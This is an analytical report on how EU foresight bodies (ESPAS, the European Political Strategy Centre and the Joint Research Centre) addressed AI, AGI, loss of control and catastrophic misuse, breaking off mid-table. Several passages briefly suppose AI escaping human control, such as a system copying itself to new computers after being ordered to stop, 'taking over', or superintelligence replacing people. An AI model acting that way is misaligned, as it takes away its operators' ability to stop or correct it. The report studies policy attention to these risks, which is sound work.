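# How European Union foresight treated artificial intelligence: ESPAS, the European Political Strategy Centre and the Joint Research Centre

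## The EU's foresight bodies and how to read their reports

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions, rather than to predict one outcome. Governments from Finland to Singapore practise it, and the European Union (EU) has had foresight units, on and off, since the late 1980s. Three EU organisations studied the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2010s: the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network of nine EU bodies; the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), a think tank inside the European Commission, the EU's executive; and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. They worked for different people and used different methods, which helps to explain why one document may spend a chapter on a danger that another doesn't mention.

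### ESPAS, a network of nine bodies

ESPAS began in the European Parliament. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Long-term strategic analysis for EU policy-making* (2013), a 2009 resolution of the Parliament called for a system like that of the United States' National Intelligence Council, whose staff publish a report on global trends after each presidential election. Parliament secured a pilot project in the EU's 2010 budget, and the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency for research on foreign and security policy, produced the first trends report in April 2012. A second phase followed, for which Bontoux's *ESPAS The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System* (2022) gives a budget of €2 million for 2012 to 2014. Independent think tanks wrote three studies, on the economy, society and geopolitics, under the supervision of EU officials.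 A synthesis for the incoming presidents of the EU institutions came out in March 2015. ESPAS now publishes a global trends report every five years, in the run-up to the European elections, according to its *At the heart of EU foresight*. The next is due in early 2029.

EU Monitor's *ESPAS Annual Conference 2019, Brussels* (2019) lists four of the nine bodies as full partners: the Parliament, the Commission, the Council of the European Union (where national ministers meet) and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps. It lists the other five as observers: the EUISS, the European Court of Auditors, the European Investment Bank and two advisory bodies, the Committee of the Regions and the European Economic and Social Committee. Cooperation was voluntary and took place between officials, not politicians. Noonan called ESPAS an "informal network" in the Parliament's notice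 of the 2019 report. ESPAS could not make any of the nine bodies act on what it published.

In 2013 the Parliament had asked for analysis that was both independent and "inter-institutional", which are hard to combine. The 2019 report had a named lead author, Florence Gaub, then deputy director of the EUISS, but it also came out of a year of consultation with officials from eight EU bodies, along with academics and think-tank staff. A text with that many readers at the drafting stage probably keeps what most of them can accept, so odd or alarming ideas could have dropped out without anyone censoring them.

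### The EPSC, a president's think tank

Jean-Claude Juncker set up the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC) in November 2014, the month he became Commission president, and it worked directly under his authority. In the EPSC's *2018 Annual Activity Report* (2019), the staff set no numerical target for the relevance of their advice. Instead, they recorded the "full satisfaction" that Juncker and his cabinet (his private office) had expressed in meetings and by e-mail. They also conceded that they could not plan all their work in advance, because the cabinet made requests as needs arose.

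Commission President Juncker chose the topics of the European Political Strategy Centre's Strategic Notes, the series that includes the centre's 2018 paper on AI, but the notes did not speak for the Commission. *In Defence of Europe* (2015), an early issue, says on its first page that the views are the authors' and do not necessarily match the Commission's.

Juncker picked an outsider, Ann Mettler, to run the centre, and the European Commission (2014) announced her appointment on 1 December 2014. She had co-founded the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, and had earlier worked for the World Economic Forum. According to ESPAS's own history, the EPSC led the Commission's part in ESPAS and its head chaired the ESPAS steering group, while the Parliament supplied the secretariat. Mettler directed the EPSC when it published its AI note in 2018, and she signed the foreword to the ESPAS trends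 report a year later. Because of this connection, where the two documents agree about AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

When Ursula von der Leyen succeeded Juncker in 2019, she replaced the EPSC with an advisory service called Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action (IDEA). According to the European Commission's *Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action*, IDEA also reports directly to the president and has foresight among its tasks. Merritt, the founder of the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, complains in the opinion piece *Long-term EU thinking* that nobody ever explained the decision satisfactorily. Merritt adds that Jacques Delors had a forward-studies unit in his private office and José Manuel Barroso had a Bureau of European Policy Advisers, and that neither lasted. The EPSC's papers were therefore all published within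 a five-year period, before the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

### The JRC, a science service

The JRC is far older and larger. It dates from the 1957 Euratom Treaty, under which European states pooled their civil nuclear research, and its work now covers almost every field of EU policy (Joint Research Centre, 2024). It has laboratories in five countries. In *Spotlight on the JRC*, Bellan (2022) put the staff at about 2,800, nearly 70 per cent of them in scientific or technical posts, and described the service as "policy neutral", with no policy agenda of its own.

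Though neutral, the JRC is a department of the Commission, and much of its work responds to requests from other departments. Its Competence Centre on Foresight, which opened in June 2018, runs scenario exercises, expert surveys and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of developments that may become important). The European Commission's *About the Competence Centre on Foresight* describes these studies as tailored to the needs of the policy departments. The centre also takes part in ESPAS, so the two are less separate than they appear.

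The JRC keeps its findings separate from the Commission's policy. *Artificial Intelligence* (Craglia, 2018) opens with the usual notice that the scientific output does not imply a policy position of the Commission. A JRC report's discussion or omission of human-level machines therefore does not show whether the Commission took the idea seriously.

### Foresight, forecasts and the fear of frightening people

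A forecast is a claim that a particular thing will happen, often with a date or a probability. In *Global Trends to 2030*, Gaub (2019) distinguishes forecasting from foresight. For example, stating how many people will have internet access in 2030 is forecasting, while working out the consequences, such as faster trade, is foresight. In Gaub's view, prediction treats the future as fixed, whereas foresight describes several possible futures and how people might reach each one.

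Gaub sorts the material by how certain it is. Megatrends are large, slow developments already under way, which governments can hardly change within a decade. Catalysts are faster and less certain, and speed up or slow down other trends. Game-changers are decisions still open to policymakers, which the report phrases as questions. Gaub trusts megatrends more when they have more years of data behind them, as urbanisation and global temperature do. In 2019 there was no such data for a machine that nobody had built or an attack that nobody had carried out, so these could enter such a report only through the less certain categories.

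Most writing about the future is pessimistic, Gaub argues, partly because people lean towards the negative and partly because grave statements attract attention. The pessimism does not make it more accurate, and it can stop people from acting. Gaub calls this the Cassandra Curse, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The more catastrophic the news, the less likely people are to act on it, because the change needed looks too big. Pictures of dying cancer patients, for example, have not stopped people from smoking. Gaub concludes that good foresight "is not one which terrifies: it is one which promotes action".

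The smoking example is weak evidence for a rule about governments, because a smoker faces a frightening fact alone and has a habit to break, while a ministry can assign it to a team with a budget. But the rule matters even if it is unsound, because it gives authors a reason to soften or omit an extreme risk regardless of how likely they think it is.

Gaub did not apply it strictly. The 2019 ESPAS report lists the extinction of humankind, "at worst", among the possible results of further warming after 2030. Climate change had been measured for decades and had familiar remedies, such as cleaner energy and less livestock, so the report could pair a terrifying possibility with something for officials to do. An AI catastrophe had far less measurement behind it and fewer familiar remedies. If the wish to promote action kept any risks out of the report, they were probably those for which a drafter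 had no remedy to offer.

Political caution may have had the same effect. Merritt thinks EU institutions are blunt about safe subjects but turn bland when they might stir up conflict, and contrasts the JRC's sharp warnings about global concentrations of wealth with its mild report on ageing in Europe. Two examples in an opinion column don't prove that this is a habit, and neither is about AI.

### The basic terms

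Craglia and colleagues define AI very broadly, as any machine or algorithm that can observe its environment, learn, and take intelligent actions or propose decisions based on that experience. This definition covers a spam filter that learns from its mistakes and would also cover a machine that outthinks every human being, so more specific terms are necessary.

Narrow AI performs only limited, well-defined tasks, such as reading X-rays or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the JRC's 2018 report calls "general AI", matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence. An AGI need not be superintelligent, so a writer may expect AGI and still doubt that superintelligence would follow.

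Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the collapse of vital services. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. If a terrorist group has an AI system design a pathogen, that is misuse, because the system does exactly what its users want. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, for example if a system keeps copying itself to new computers after its operators have ordered it to stop. The two dangers also need different remedies. Limits on who may use a powerful system help a good deal against terrorists but do very little about a system that its own makers cannot switch off.

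Misuse also varies in scale. EU documents often discuss fraud, fake videos and ordinary hacking, which are forms of misuse but not catastrophic unless the harm is enormous. Catastrophic misuse does not require AGI, since a narrow program that proposes toxic molecules could be enough. A document can therefore treat catastrophe as a serious risk without mentioning AGI.

### Four levels of attention

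This report uses four levels to describe how far a document considered AGI or catastrophic misuse, because the answer is usually somewhere between yes and no. The examples below are invented, and all of them concern loss of control.

| Level of attention | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Absent | A chapter on AI covers jobs, privacy and investment, and never raises the possibility that people could lose control of a system. |
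| Mentioned | "Some scientists fear that machines may one day escape human control." |
| Assessed with reasons | "Loss of control is unlikely this decade, because today's systems cannot carry out long plans unaided. If that changes, so does our judgement." |
| Tied to a policy response | "Operators may be unable to stop such a system. No one should connect it to a power grid without a tested way to shut it down." |

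The scale measures how much attention a report gives to a subject, not how much alarm it expresses or whether it turned out to be right. A report that examines AGI for two pages and rejects it with reasons scores higher than one that expresses concern about it in half a sentence.

A document that never uses the term "AGI" may still discuss the idea as "general AI", "strong AI", "human-level machine intelligence" or "the singularity", so a word search alone will miss some references. Published documents are also only part of what these bodies produced. The EPSC's activity report lists internal papers and briefings for the president's cabinet alongside the public ones. Gaub also told readers that the 2019 report would not capture every trend. Calling an idea "absent" therefore describes only the published text and leaves open what its authors believed or discussed.

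Readers can make the opposite mistake at least as easily, by taking a single mention as proof of analysis. The clause about human extinction in the 2019 report, taken alone, would count only as a mention, however dramatic the word, as would a passing reference to superintelligence in a list of people's worries.

### The main documents by date

- April 2012: *Global Trends 2030: Citizens in an Interconnected and Polycentric World*, by the EUISS for the ESPAS pilot project
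- March 2015: the first ESPAS synthesis report
- 27 March 2018: *The Age of Artificial Intelligence: Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines*, an EPSC Strategic Note
- 16 May 2018: *10 Trends Shaping Innovation in the Digital Age*, an EPSC paper
- 4 December 2018: *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, by the JRC
- April 2019: *Global Trends to 2030: Challenges and Choices for Europe*, by ESPAS
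- 2024: *Global Trends to 2040: Choosing Europe's Future*, by ESPAS

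## Trend reports: AI in ESPAS's global trends series

A trend report starts with observable developments and works out where they may lead. ESPAS has published four, in 2012, 2015, 2019 and 2024, and their language about AI grew stronger over time. The 2012 report had no headline trend about technology, while the 2024 report described AI "taking over" as an extreme risk. The 2015 and 2019 reports treated AI mostly as a matter of jobs and of competition with China and the United States. The 2019 report also mentioned the possibility that machines might rival or dominate people, but gave no argument either way.

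### From citizens to automation, 2012 and 2015

ESPAS commissioned EUISS's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) as a study of the political and economic conditions in which the EU would work for decades to come. According to *Pilot Project*, ESPAS's short history of the exercise, the report focused on citizens' rights, demands and expectations rather than on relations between states, the more usual subject. At the Washington launch that May, EUISS (2012) presented three trends: individuals were gaining power, resources were growing scarcer as the climate changed, and the world was acquiring more centres of power.

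None of these trends concerns machines, and an analyst working from visible developments had little reason to add one when the report went to press in March 2012. That autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which convinced many researchers that such networks were worth their time and money. Much of today's AI came from the research that followed.

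By 2015 technology had become one of ESPAS's five global trends. That year's report introduces AI as something that, together with big data, would offer new ways to manage uncertainty and complexity. The technology chapter then lists eleven developments expected on a massive scale by 2030, from cloud computing to synthetic biology. One of the eleven entries groups AI with robots and nanotechnology, and the report predicts that this combination would replace people in repetitive production and even in household services. It also predicts that by around 2025 "self-teaching" algorithms would let vehicles, small drones and humanlike robots operate on their own.

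The passage is two sentences long and cites no source for either, but its predictions were bold for 2015 and right about the direction of change. By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several cities, although humanlike robots were still mostly in trials.

The 2015 report sorted its claims by certainty. Projections extended present conditions into the future, uncertainties were known trends with an unknown course, and "wild cards" were improbable but deeply disruptive developments or sudden events. The report classed the rapid rise of autonomous decision-making as a projection. Its wild cards for technology were a breakthrough in life expectancy, a major cyber-war, and an ethical, religious or social backlash over inequality or privacy. Artificial general intelligence fits the definition of a wild card well, but it isn't on the list. Nor is it among the possible negative turning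 points in the summary, which are a financial crisis, a pandemic, an energy crisis and a conflict in the Asia-Pacific region.

The technology chapter contains speculation about life on other planets but none about what a thinking machine might mean. A page in the middle of the chapter presents invented space news from 2030, in which astronauts have captured an asteroid and a habitable planet called Gamma has lost all its oxygen in under three years, forcing humanity to reconsider the definition of life. The same page mentions in passing that "independent decision algorithms" have opened a new chapter in conflicts between unequal opponents.

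The concerns about technology were economic. The summary warns of unemployment, greater inequality and poorer middle classes, and describes the EU as badly prepared for a technological revolution that could widen the gap between winners and losers.

### Why technology became a catalyst in 2019

The 2019 report dropped the wild cards. In their place Gaub used the megatrends, catalysts and game-changers described earlier, with seven subjects in each.

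| Category | Time span | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Megatrends | A decade or more | Climate change, population, cities, economic growth, energy, connectivity, the spread of power |
| Catalysts | Six months to five years, treated up to 2025 | Trade, food and water, warfare, terrorism, technology, migration, populism |
| Game-changers | Decisions open now | Climate, ageing, technology, Europe's place in the world, conflict, democracy, equality |

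Gaub seems to have hesitated over how to classify technology. The chapter first calls it a "meta-trend", because it runs through almost everything else in human life, and then places it among the catalysts, because it develops much faster than a megatrend. Speed is the only reason the chapter gives for this classification, and it is a weak one, since a development can be both fast and long-lasting. Computers have improved quickly for more than half a century, and the chapter describes technological progress as ongoing.

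Connectivity, which is also largely digital technology, did become a megatrend, perhaps because connections are easy to count. The report gives a figure of 27 billion connected devices for 2017 and projects 125 billion for 2030. Gaub explains that trade would have been a megatrend until recently, but protectionism and Brexit had made its future less certain. The categories therefore reflect confidence in a trend at least as much as the speed of change.

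The choice mattered because catalysts had a horizon of 2025. Although the report's title refers to 2030, its technology chapter looks only about six years ahead, so AGI that might arrive in 2035, or even in 2029, fell outside its scope. Gaub also expected catalysts to take up much of decision-makers' time because they require a quick reaction. The category therefore gave them a good reason to retrain workers whose jobs may soon disappear, but no reason to prepare for AGI that may be fifteen years away.

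The short horizon doesn't fully explain what the chapter leaves out. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well before 2025, but the chapter doesn't mention software that writes text or holds a conversation. Besides AI, it singles out connected household devices, advanced robotics, wearable devices and 3D printing.

### A rival intelligence, and robots that will not dominate

The most striking sentence in the technology chapter, set alone in large type, is "Machine intelligence is beginning to rival human intelligence." Gaub presents this as the new element in a long history of technical progress. In the next sentence, she moves it from the present to the future, writing that it "will happen in the coming years already" because people expect innovation in the five fields just mentioned. Most of these fields have little to do with the claim, since wearable devices and 3D printers don't make a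 machine more intelligent.

The sources don't help much. The claim about rivalry has no note of its own, and the paragraph's first note cites a consultancy's paper on the geopolitics of 5G, the mobile-phone standard. The next note, for a figure of €2.2 trillion for the market in key digital technologies by 2025, cites a Nigerian newspaper article. Its headline gives $23 trillion for the digital economy, which may be a broader measure. Neither figure measures what a machine can do.

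By 2019, machines rivalled people at some narrow tasks. They had done so at chess since the 1990s, and in 2016 a program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. If the sentence means only this, it is true but not new. It could also mean that machines were starting to rival human intelligence in general, and so that AGI was approaching, which would probably make it the most important sentence in the report.

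The rest of the chapter fits the modest reading. Gaub turns at once to employment and expects machines to take over repetitive and mechanical work, with drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators among the hardest hit. Machines that rivalled human intelligence in general would take over other kinds of work too. The list of jobs cites page 122 of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark. The book is largely about machines more intelligent than people and what could become of humanity after they arrive, but the report uses it only for a point about jobs.

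On the same page, the report says that the loss of jobs to robots "does not mean we are heading towards a world where robots dominate humans". This is compatible with the sentence about rivalry, because a machine can equal or beat people at a task, as chess programs do, without having power over them. But Gaub doesn't make this argument or any other. A cross-reference points to the later pages on managing technology, which don't return to the subject.

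The assurance also treats domination as an extreme form of automation, as if robots might take so many jobs that they ended up in charge. Few people who worry about AI have this in mind. They more often fear loss of control, which could happen even in an economy with full employment.

### The executives' dates

Gaub's dates come from a survey that the World Economic Forum published in 2015, in which more than 800 executives and experts in information and communications technology estimated when various technologies would reach a "tipping point". The ESPAS report reprints the average year for 21 of these points, ranging from 2018 to 2027. It lists robots in services for 2021, AI in white-collar jobs for 2025, and both AI in decision-making and driverless cars for 2026.

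The date for white-collar jobs looks reasonable in hindsight, since office workers were using AI widely by 2025. But the chart is too vague to score these forecasts properly, because it gives a label and a year for each tipping point without defining which event would count. Averaging also hides disagreement. If half of the respondents had said 2020 and the other half 2032, the chart would show 2026, just as it would if everyone had said 2026.

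The sample is another weakness, because people who run technology companies know their products well but have an interest in believing that customers will soon want them. Their answers were also more than three years old by April 2019, in a field that Gaub had called a catalyst because it moves so fast.

More importantly, none of the chart's 21 labels refers to a machine that can do most of what people do, so even if every respondent had expected AGI by 2030, the chart could not have shown it. By 2019, AI researchers had already given their expectations for AGI in other surveys, but the report uses none of them.

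Gaub writes in the main text that the change in the labour market will probably be "incremental" and not sudden, and cites the Forum's survey of tipping points in a note as support. The survey is an odd source for this claim, because a tipping point is normally the moment when change stops being gradual. The average years it gives for 21 technologies might suggest that the changes would be spread over a decade, but they can't show that any one of them would be gradual.

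### Seven questions about technology

The report's section on game-changers was about choices, so a reader would expect to find precautions there. Its pages on technology begin by observing that rapid progress seems to raise, "for some", a mainly philosophical question about what it means to be human in the age of AI. Gaub gives long-run questions about AI only this sentence before turning to policy, where she discusses geopolitics and economics and describes Europe as "still playing catch up".

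Seven policy questions follow. Does Europe want to shape digital ethics with its own carefully adjusted rules? Is it willing to invest, deregulate, anticipate and legislate? Will it adopt a digital strategy to address the social and economic effects of innovation, and retrain people whose jobs are at risk? Will it counter technologies that undermine democracy and human rights? Will people learn to cope with too much information and too much help from machines? Are individuals and societies equipped for "hyper-progress"?

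"Hyper-progress" is the only term here that might cover AGI. The report doesn't define it, so it might equally mean that people will struggle to keep up with everyday technology such as their phones. None of the questions is about whether operators could switch off a system, who should have access to a dangerous one, or what tests a developer should run before releasing it. Anyone can ask who would be able to turn a machine off, so such questions were not too technical for the format.

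The recurring danger is that someone else will get there first. Gaub warns that if Europe fails to respond, others will, and the technology chapter contains nearly the same sentence about shaping innovation. The foreword's only mention of AI is that Europe lags behind China and the United States. The remedy that comes with figures is more spending on research and development, which stood at 2.03 per cent of the EU's economic output against a target of 3 per cent, compared with 3.29 per cent in Japan and 2.79 per cent in the United States. These figures are useful to a finance ministry, but they do not help an official judge whether powerful AI might be dangerous, and more spending could even bring such a system closer.

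### Extinction from warming

Gaub wrote very differently about the climate. The report names human extinction as the worst result of warming, and its section on policy choices opens by stating that climate decisions will determine the future "of humankind as a species". The climate pages also refer to "runaway" climate change and warn that the world may reach a tipping point after which changes become uncontrollable.

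The evidence for warming itself was certainly better than the evidence for machines rivalling people. The report cites the United Nations' climate panel for its temperature projection and gives figures for disaster losses and crop failures. But the sentence about extinction has no note, and it concerns the years after 2030, outside the period the report was supposed to cover. The data supported the warming trend, and Gaub then went beyond the data to describe where it might end. Gaub did not take the same step with the claim that machines were starting to rival people, which would have meant asking what would happen once they had caught up.

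The report does not avoid apocalyptic claims either. Its chapter on population recalls the 1970s predictions that humanity would run out of food, and notes that the famine never came. Gaub knew how such warnings can age, but still included one about the climate. The conclusion recommends boldness and says that good foresight need not be accurate but must be "creative, counterintuitive, and even slightly controversial", conditions that AGI would have met in 2019.

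The two subjects probably differed in what the institutions agreed on. By then almost every institution in ESPAS accepted that climate change was urgent, and the EU already had 2030 targets to cite. On AI, the shared view was that Europe had fallen behind, and a warning that the technology might be too powerful is awkward to combine with a demand for more of it.

### The 2024 report and its reviewer

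The next edition, *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), came out in April 2024, seventeen months after the release of ChatGPT. It extended the horizon by ten years and dropped the three categories, including the one that had contained AI and ended after five years. It covered ten trends side by side, with a five-page chapter on technology under the heading of convergence and acceleration.

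The report discusses AI, but its three-page executive summary never uses the term. The summary's paragraph on technology covers faster adoption, rivalry between powers, and difficulties with regulation and standards. The closest the summary comes to a policy choice about AI is a question about how EU rules can encourage innovation while guarding against potential harm.

*Future-Proofing Europe* (2024), a review by the outside think tank ICFG (now the Centre for Future Generations), quotes stronger language from the body of the ESPAS report. One quoted passage says that generative AI, which produces text and images, "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded". Another warns of an "extreme risk" of AI "taking over" and causing real catastrophes, then raises the possibility that malign actors could misuse new technologies. The review also quotes the expectation that generative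 AI could be "a peer in human collaboration" towards 2040.

None of these quotations uses the term AGI. "Peer" comes close to the idea, although an AI could be a good colleague in one kind of work without matching people in most others. "Taking over" means loss of control, a clear change from the 2019 view that robots would not dominate anyone. The quoted passage describes the possible downsides as "unquantified" and doesn't explain how a takeover might happen or what would make it more or less likely. The remarks on governance that ICFG quotes concern the accelerating progress of technology in general and the limits of existing policy tools.

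ICFG praised the report for recognising these risks but argued that it still underestimated AI. Machines might become peers well before 2040, ICFG said, depending on how one defines "peer". By late 2026 this looks right, at least for software and mathematics. ICFG also objected to the focus on generative AI, which is only one part of general-purpose AI. It saw early signs of persuasion, long-term planning, autonomous decision-making and situational awareness (a system's grasp of its own circumstances). This second objection is more serious, because a system could hardly escape its operators' control without some of these abilities, and a reader who thinks of AI as a tool for producing text will not look for them.

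The review is less reliable on pandemics, where it contradicts itself. ICFG first credits the ESPAS report with highlighting risks "such as engineered pandemics", then a few paragraphs later criticises it for overlooking pandemics from engineered pathogens. The criticism is more detailed, and ICFG supports it with evidence that gene-editing tools and home laboratory kits have made dangerous organisms easier to create. ICFG was also comparing the ESPAS report with its own recent report on five emerging technologies, so it was likely to notice where its own priorities were missing.

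The wording of ESPAS's reports may influence policy. ICFG points out that the 2019 report stressed the climate shortly before the Commission made the European Green Deal its central programme. That timing doesn't prove influence. Commission officials had helped to prepare the report, so the report and the Green Deal may both reflect what officials in Brussels already thought.

### The level of attention in each report

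| Report | Machines that match people | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, headline trends | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2015, technology trend | Absent | Absent | Absent; cyber-war is a wild card, with no link to AI |
| 2019, trends and policy questions | Mentioned | Mentioned, and dismissed | Absent; smaller-scale misuse is mentioned |
| 2024, passages quoted by ICFG | Mentioned | Mentioned as an extreme risk | Mentioned in general terms |

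The 2019 entry for loss of control is the most debatable. Gaub took a position on whether robots would dominate people, which is more than a passing reference to other people's fears. But Gaub gave no reason for it, so readers cannot check it or tell which new facts should change it, and the entry stays at "mentioned". The 2024 warning also gives no reason, although it leans toward the opposite view.

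### What a trend can and cannot register

Extrapolation works best for things that are easy to count and slow to change. Gaub reports that population projections over four decades were accurate to within 4 per cent, while only 60 per cent of predictions about migration came true. But even population forecasts can change. The 2015 report projected that world population would peak at about 8.3 billion around 2030, and treated growth to 11 or 12 billion as a wild card. Four years later, the ESPAS table showed growth to 11.2 billion by 2100 as the United Nations' middle projection, with 8.6 billion in 2030.

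The 2015 and 2019 ESPAS reports tracked connected devices, market values and threatened jobs. These figures describe how far a technology has spread, and they would look much the same however capable the underlying systems were. ESPAS could have used the same method to track what AI systems were able to do from year to year. The resulting trend would not have given a date for AGI, but it would have made the possibility hard to leave out.

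Loss of control is harder to project from trends because it involves a threshold. A curve may show a system improving steadily without showing the point at which its operators can no longer stop it. Catastrophic misuse depends on what an attacker decides to do, and an analyst who relies on the record will tend to assume it is unlikely because it hasn't happened yet.

The series contains an example of this from outside AI. The 2015 report listed an uncontrolled global pandemic with systemic effects as a wild card and mentioned a major pandemic again in its summary. The 2019 report had no category for wild cards and gave pandemics only a few lines in the chapter on connectivity. Gaub noted there that travel increased the risk, and added that no pandemic had ever killed more than 6 per cent of the world's population. (The Black Death almost certainly killed a larger share.) COVID-19 began to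 spread within a year. Noonan and colleagues later observed that experts had been improving their knowledge of conflicts and financial weaknesses when the crisis came from the health sector.

The earlier drafters included a pandemic because they had a heading that required them to list improbable disasters, not because they knew more about viruses. The 2019 report had no such heading under which AGI could appear. It uses the word "superintelligence" once, in one of two imagined futures for 2030, where there was no need to show that a trend was already under way.

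## Scenarios: the futures drawn for 2030 and 2040

A scenario describes a possible future to show the consequences of choices or events. It needs only a believable path from the present, so it can include a war or a new kind of machine long before any data on it exist. ESPAS's 2019 scenarios and the JRC's 2023 ones include the end of NATO, plans to mine the moon and the collapse of life in the sea, but they mention superintelligence in only one clause, in the ESPAS report.

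### How a scenario exercise works

In the simplest method, a group chooses the two drivers, or forces, that it considers most important and most uncertain, and crosses them in a grid. If it picks the speed of AI progress and the strength of cooperation between governments, the grid gives four worlds, each combining slow or fast progress with weak or strong cooperation. The group must describe all four, including fast progress with weak cooperation, even if every member thinks that combination unlikely. If the group picked energy prices and migration instead, its scenarios might not cover advanced AI at all.

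Other groups combine many small pieces into stories. The choice of pieces matters just as much, and so does the plausibility check by other experts that usually follows. An event that most of these experts find far-fetched may be left out.

In the introduction to the 2019 ESPAS report, Gaub made a good argument for taking such events seriously. She wrote that simple extrapolation is not foresight, because the unknown part of the future lies in developments that nobody can see yet and in unexpected interactions between trends.

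### Two futures for 2030

The 2019 report closes with two short scenarios, which depend only on whether Europe and other governments act. The scenario in which they act has nearly all the good outcomes and almost none of the bad ones. Gaub describes the two as extremes and expects the real 2030 to fall somewhere between them. Neither scenario covers a future in which Europe does everything the report recommends and AI still goes wrong.

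In the scenario with action, warming stays within 1.5 degrees, populist parties lose support, and Europeans spend 80 per cent of their lives in good health, up from 63 per cent. AI takes over repetitive work, while people keep "the main jobs" and steer AI to support their own well-being. An international agreement on autonomous machines in warfare keeps people in charge of lethal decisions. Gaub points to a proposal by the United Nations Secretary-General as a model for the agreement.

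Some details in these pages seem to have had little thought, so it is risky to treat any single clause as a considered judgement. In this scenario, for example, Europe raises its research spending from about 2 per cent of economic output to the 3 per cent target by 2020, one year after the report came out, and Gaub does not explain how.

Without action, warming passes two degrees and climate change pushes more than 100 million people into extreme poverty. Gaub gives three examples of the unintended consequences of unregulated advances in technology: robots in warfare kill indiscriminately, "the unchecked evolution of superintelligence replaces human intelligence", and the abuse of big data undermines democracies "and even free will".

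### The superintelligence clause

The clause is the second item in a list that opens with "for instance". Gaub supplies notes for the climate and health passages of the same scenario but none for the paragraph on technology. She gives no likelihood, and no date other than the scenario's own. If the clause is taken literally, superintelligence would arrive within eleven years, far sooner than most AI researchers surveyed at the time expected even human-level machines.

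What happens is also unclear. "Replaces" could mean that machines do the work that once needed clever people, make the important decisions, or supplant humanity. "Evolution" suggests a system that develops without anybody building it. Gaub doesn't say who made the superintelligence, what checks were missing or how it came to replace anyone.

Nothing else in the scenario depends on the clause about superintelligence replacing human intelligence. Europeans still exercise too little, which costs EU countries €46.5 billion a year in healthcare. Europe still falls behind China in innovation, and populist parties win votes from people who have lost their jobs. It is hard to see why Europe's place in the innovation rankings would matter if a superintelligence had replaced human intelligence.

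The stated cause is unregulated technology, so the implied remedy is regulation. But European rules could restrain a superintelligence only if someone built or sold it in Europe, or if other countries adopted similar rules, and the same report puts China and the United States ahead in AI. The scenario with action mentions an international agreement to deal with autonomous weapons, but no law, treaty or institution that enables people to steer AI. None of the report's seven policy questions about technology is about preventing a superintelligence. The closest is about Europe's willingness to deregulate and legislate, which could mean fewer rules as easily as more.

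One could still reasonably argue that ESPAS did consider superintelligence. The report names one of the most extreme outcomes of AI development, attributes it to a failure of government and contrasts it with a future in which people stay in control. The one-page scenario is meant to illustrate, and Gaub gives no likelihoods for most of its other events. The clause also appears in a prominent place, because the introduction advises the busiest readers to skip straight to the two scenarios. It stayed in the report through the year of consultation with EU officials, who could have objected to it.

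Their silence is weak evidence, though, since officials may let a phrase pass because it commits them to nothing. The report's technology chapter includes an unexplained assurance that robots will not dominate humans, which nobody reconciled with the scenario. A busy reader who followed the advice would have learned that superintelligence is bad and that regulation might stop it, but not what superintelligence is or which regulation would help.

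On this report's scale, the clause counts as a mention. Gaub blames the lack of regulation, which is some reason to rate it at the top level, a tie to a policy response. But a call to regulate technology in general gives officials nothing specific to do about superintelligence, whereas diplomats can negotiate an agreement that keeps people in charge of lethal decisions.

### The JRC's four worlds of 2040

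The JRC's work on 2040 began with a study of "open strategic autonomy", the EU's phrase for being able to act independently while staying open to trade. According to the European Commission, Covid-19 had drawn attention to the subject by disrupting medical supplies. *Looking at the future of EU's Open Strategic Autonomy by 2040* reports that more than a hundred experts and stakeholders took part over nine months, from EU institutions, member states, universities, think tanks, businesses and civil society.

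The 2021 study covered geopolitics, technology, the economy, the environment and society. Its four scenarios were Green Leadership, Complex Prosperity, Economic Growth Above All and Retreat Inwards. The JRC's summary of the technology findings recommends helping start-ups to grow and writing rules that encourage innovation in line with EU values. As in the ESPAS report, the concern is Europe's position in technology, which was almost inevitable given the study's subject.

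JRC staff then refined the scenarios into a set for general use across EU policy. Their *Reference Foresight Scenarios of the Global Standing of the European Union* (2023) describes the process in unusual detail. A working group from 20 Commission departments held eight online workshops. Its members first listed 49 assumptions about the EU in 2040 that the scenarios might need to challenge, such as that the euro still exists and that no major war involves Europe. They then chose issues to research, using "general ignorance, unfamiliarity, discomfort, and curiosity" as their main criteria.

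The JRC turned the research into cards, each with a question about the future and several possible answers. Small groups produced 22 short stories, each from three to five cards, and the organisers sorted the stories into four scenarios. Experts from universities, industry, think tanks and civil society helped check that the results were plausible.

This is a good procedure for finding surprises, and the participants were willing to imagine drastic change. One of the 22 stories is titled "Extinction rebellion seizes power", presumably after the climate protest movement. AGI should have done well under criteria such as unfamiliarity and discomfort, yet none of the 49 assumptions is about AI. The two closest are that Europe strikes the right balance in technology regulation and that digital society rests on rights and fairness. The exercise could only challenge assumptions that someone had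 noticed, and nobody listed the assumption that people will still do most of the skilled thinking in 2040, or that they will be able to switch off their machines.

Seven drivers, all in the form of questions, shaped the final scenarios:

- Which social values dominate globally?
- What is the nature of geopolitical power?
- How has global society reacted to environmental degradation?
- How have food, water, energy and health developed?
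- Which technologies are predominant?
- How does Europe function?
- Which countries belong to Europe's institutions?

The Joint Research Centre treats the first five as matters over which EU decision-makers have little or no direct influence. Gaub had assumed almost the reverse about technology, since regulation determines how it turns out in her scenarios. The JRC also asks which kinds of technology are widespread, so a list of popular technologies is enough to answer the question without anyone having to consider how capable they might become.

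| Scenario | The world in 2040 | The part of AI and automation | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | Countries and regional blocs turn inwards | AI has no named role; the internet has split into regional networks | 3°C |
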